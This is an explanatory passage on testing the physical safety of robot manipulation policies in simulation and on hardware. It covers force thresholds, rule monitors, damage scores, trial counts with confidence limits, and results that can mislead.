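The thresholds should not come from the policy under test. If a builder sets the force limit at the level the policy exceeds in 5 per cent of its runs, the violation rate will be 5 per cent however hard the robot hits things.

Fan and colleagues accept a threshold only if it comes from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark. They base their 200 N force limits on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, although they don't claim that it certifies anything about furniture. They also tried limiting twisting loads at contacts, such as those from levering a drawer open, and three policies broke the limit in 4 to 6.5 per cent of runs. But they left this constraint out of the scores because the 87 N·m limit came from the data sheet for the arm's joints, which doesn't show how much twisting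 a contact can bear.

Some requirements concern the order of events. *MANIGUARD* checks such rules at every step of a simulated run. In one task, a jar must stay on the table until it is closed, and it must never fall to the floor or tilt more than 30°. The simulator reports whether the jar is on the table, closed and upright, and a small program for each rule keeps track of what has happened. If the jar leaves the table while open, the program records a permanent violation. The run continues, so the tester also learns whether the robot finished the task.

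Such a monitor checks only the rules written for it. For example, once the jar has been closed on the table, the ordering rule stays satisfied even if the jar falls open in mid-air.

A monitor may also be too insensitive to detect anything. In the benchmark's tasks on a cluttered table, seven policies had no violations in 5,775 runs, although some never completed a task. In these tasks, a dry object breaks the rules if it falls to the floor or tilts more than 45°, so shoving a cup across the table doesn't count. Before trusting a result of zero violations, a tester should stage one and check that the monitor detects it.

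The damage score of Balaji and colleagues instead measures the consequences of the robot's actions. For each part of an object, the simulator separates contact forces along the direction of acceleration, as in an impact, from forces across it, as in squeezing. It adds the two with different weights, because some objects, such as paper cups, survive a drop better than a squeeze. A total above the part's threshold lowers that part's health, and the object's health is that of its most damaged part. Someone has to set the weights and thresholds by hand, and the damage models are approximate.

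The two approaches detect different problems. A robot that lifts an open jar without spilling anything breaks the ordering rule but does no damage. A robot that slams the closed jar into a shelf may damage the jar and the shelf without breaking any of the jar rules.

### Testing the boundary by itself

A simulator can start the robot in any state and record whether an attempt to avoid the hazard succeeds. For the cart, the best attempt is full braking. For robots without such an obvious best response, the test can use the robot's real fallback controller. Any state from which that controller fails is unsafe for that robot and filter, even if a better controller could avoid the hazard.

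The tester compares these outcomes with the learned boundary and calculates two error rates. The missed-hazard rate is the share of unsafe states that the boundary classifies as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe states that it classifies as unsafe. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, if 1 per cent of the states are unsafe, a boundary that classifies every state as safe is 99 per cent accurate.

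Suppose we test the cart at full speed, at gaps spread evenly from 0 to 2 m. The learned boundary of 0.7 m is above the true one of 0.5 m, so it misses no unsafe states but raises false alarms in 13 per cent of safe ones. For the loaded cart, whose true boundary is 1.0 m, the learned one misses 30 per cent of the unsafe states.

These percentages depend on which states the tester samples. If the tester samples gaps up to 5 m, the unloaded cart's false-alarm rate falls to 4 per cent, although the boundary hasn't changed. It is therefore best to sample densely near the true boundary and also report the error in metres.

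The test should include hazards the learner has never encountered. A builder with data on walls, table edges and people's hands can leave one of these out of training, test on it, and repeat for the other two. Average performance on familiar hazards can't replace this test. For example, Feldman and colleagues' alarm missed far more collisions than intended when its recordings contained no collisions with one group of obstacles.

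### Testing policy and filter together

A robot with a good boundary can still be unsafe if the filter acts too late or pushes the policy into unfamiliar situations. The tester should run the complete robot from the same starting states with the filter on and off. Using the same protocol matters because Fan and colleagues found one model safe in 75.5 per cent of runs under one protocol and 85.0 per cent under another that had the same safety limits but different starting states and time limits.

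*MANIGUARD* changes one condition at a time, so a tester can tell which change caused a problem. It recolours the target object, rewords the instruction, moves the objects or changes the room. The recoloured object keeps its shape, weight and friction, so these tests don't show how a robot handles a heavier or more slippery object. The builder has to add tests with such objects and with delays in sensing and control.

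Conditions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the cart's filter applies full braking at 0.7 m:

| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent more mass | 0.60 m | Stops 0.10 m from the wall |
| 0.15 s delay | 0.65 m | Stops 0.05 m from the wall |
| Both | 0.75 m | Hits the wall at 0.29 m/s |

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, but the tester can at least combine the changes that used up the most margin separately.

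Some of these tests have to take place on the real robot. *MANIGUARD* compared simulated and physical results for three policies in 12 matched cases, with 30 runs per case in each setting. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. Small samples may explain part of the low correlation for violations, since six violations in 30 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 10 to 37 per cent. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and an operator judged the physical runs. Even so, a builder shouldn't quote a simulated violation rate as the rate to expect on the real robot.

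### How many trials are enough

A robot that violates a requirement in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent runs without a violation. Therefore, 300 independent runs without a violation rule out a rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the upper limit on the rate after n runs without a violation is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 runs, or 50 hours of testing at one minute per run.

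A 1 per cent limit on violations is weak for a robot in regular use, because it allows two violations a day if the robot runs 200 times.

A single violation in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and bringing it back to 1 per cent takes about 475 runs in total. If the builder fixes the cause, the count has to start again, because the fix creates a different robot. The new runs should preferably be in new scenes, since a robot repeatedly fixed and retested in the same scenes may be safe only there.

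A small test can establish little, as the hardware pilot by Fan and colleagues shows. They trained a small vision-language-action model on 200 demonstrations and ran it 40 times on a low-cost arm, with ten attempts to put each of four packages in a box. The arm had no calibrated force sensors, so one of the researchers checked the videos for objects that moved when they shouldn't have and packages that slipped or fell before the arm released them over the box.

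The arm completed the task 26 times, and four of these runs were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell but still ended up in the box. The observed rate is 15 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 34 per cent. The pilot shows that unsafe successes also happen on real hardware, but it provides little evidence of how common they are, especially since it covered only two of the benchmark's eight kinds of constraint.

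Even that interval assumes independent runs. Runs in the same scene share the same layout, lighting and obstacles, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each scene, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same scene. If ρ is 0, sharing a scene makes no difference, and if ρ is 1, every run in a scene has the same outcome.

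Suppose the tester does 30 runs in each of 10 scenes, and ρ is 0.2. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 44 independent runs, and if none has a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 7 per cent instead of 1. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 10 independent runs, and the limit is 26 per cent. Doing one run in each of 300 scenes would avoid this loss of information.

A tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test without violations, and has to use earlier runs that included some. The correlation can vary a lot between tasks. Fan and colleagues ran one model eight times from each of 20 starting states per task. On one task, 19 of the 20 states led to both safe and unsafe successes, so the starting state did not determine whether a success was safe. On another task, three states led to unsafe successes but never to a safe one.

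*MANIGUARD* ran each policy three times in each of 1,000 scenarios, which were variations on 200 tasks. The repeated runs help measure how much a policy's behaviour varies, but the 3,000 runs provide less evidence about new situations than runs in 3,000 separate scenes would.

Operators create the same problem. For example, an operator who always places the cup with its handle towards the robot never tests the other orientations. A report should therefore give the number of scenes, operators and runs.

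### Misleading results

The success rate alone can make a destructive robot look excellent. Balaji and colleagues tested the vision-language-action model GR00T on household tasks without training it further. Some of the results were:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
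| Move object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

The first three rows show the problem as soon as the two rates stand side by side. In the last row, every successful run was safe, so the share of unsafe successes would be a perfect zero. But undamaged runs have a health of 100, so the failed runs must have averaged only about 12. A test has to score failed runs for safety too. (The paper gives 30 runs per task, but all its percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 runs better. A rate of 4 per cent would then be a single run.)

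A robot that does nothing can also appear safe. *MANIGUARD* therefore records whether the robot touched any object relevant to the task, and separately calculates the violation rate for the runs in which it did. The next table compares policies before and after training on safe demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks.

| Policy | Runs with contact | Violations in those runs | Violations in all runs |
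|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| π0.5, after | 84% | 21% | 18% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, after | 89% | 42% | 37% |

After training, SmolVLA violated safety much more often across all runs because it acted far more often. When it did act, it was somewhat safer than before. Both figures matter, because people near the robot are exposed to the total number of violations, however active it is.

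Inactivity can also hide a loss of safety in new conditions. In the benchmark's jar task, the trained π0.5 policy's overall violation rate fell slightly, from 38 to 35 per cent, when the objects were moved. But the policy touched the objects in only 40 of 78 runs, down from 77, and in the runs where it did touch them, its violation rate rose from 39 to 67 per cent. A filter that keeps stopping the robot can produce the same pattern, so testers should check how often the robot still attempts the task.

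Averages can hide severe violations. Among the nine kitchen policies of Fan and colleagues, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3 per cent of runs, but the worst average severity. Unsafe successes were more common in the kitchen tasks than in the tabletop tasks (25.1 against 17.9 per cent of runs), but the most severe category was more common in the tabletop tasks (7.1 against 4.5 per cent). The severity index also scores a 4,000 N impact the same as a 400 N impact. Reporting the worst values and the number of runs above a severe threshold would reveal both problems.

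A test can also reuse the measure the robot was trained on, as Fan and colleagues did when they tested their improved version of π0.5. In nearly all of the 202 unsafe successes among their training runs, the robot had pushed another object more than 5 mm, so the improvement shows mainly that the model learned to push fewer objects.

This problem shows up as a gain that disappears under an independent measure. Balaji and colleagues used a better check in their trials on a real arm, looking for toppled objects and spilled water instead of using simulated health. Safe completions rose from 5 to 65 per cent, so the gain did not depend on the simulated score.

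Finally, simulated contact forces are partly artefacts of the simulator's contact settings, which largely determine how quickly a colliding object stops. A 1 kg object moving at 1 m/s exerts an average force of 200 N if it stops in 5 ms, but only 20 N if it stops in 50 ms. Fan and colleagues add that their simulator resolves contact once per step, which smooths out brief peaks, so its forces can also be too low. A tester can detect the problem by repeating some runs with a shorter time step and different contact stiffness. If the violation rate changes a lot, the tester needs force measurements from the real robot before using that rate to judge whether the robot is safe.
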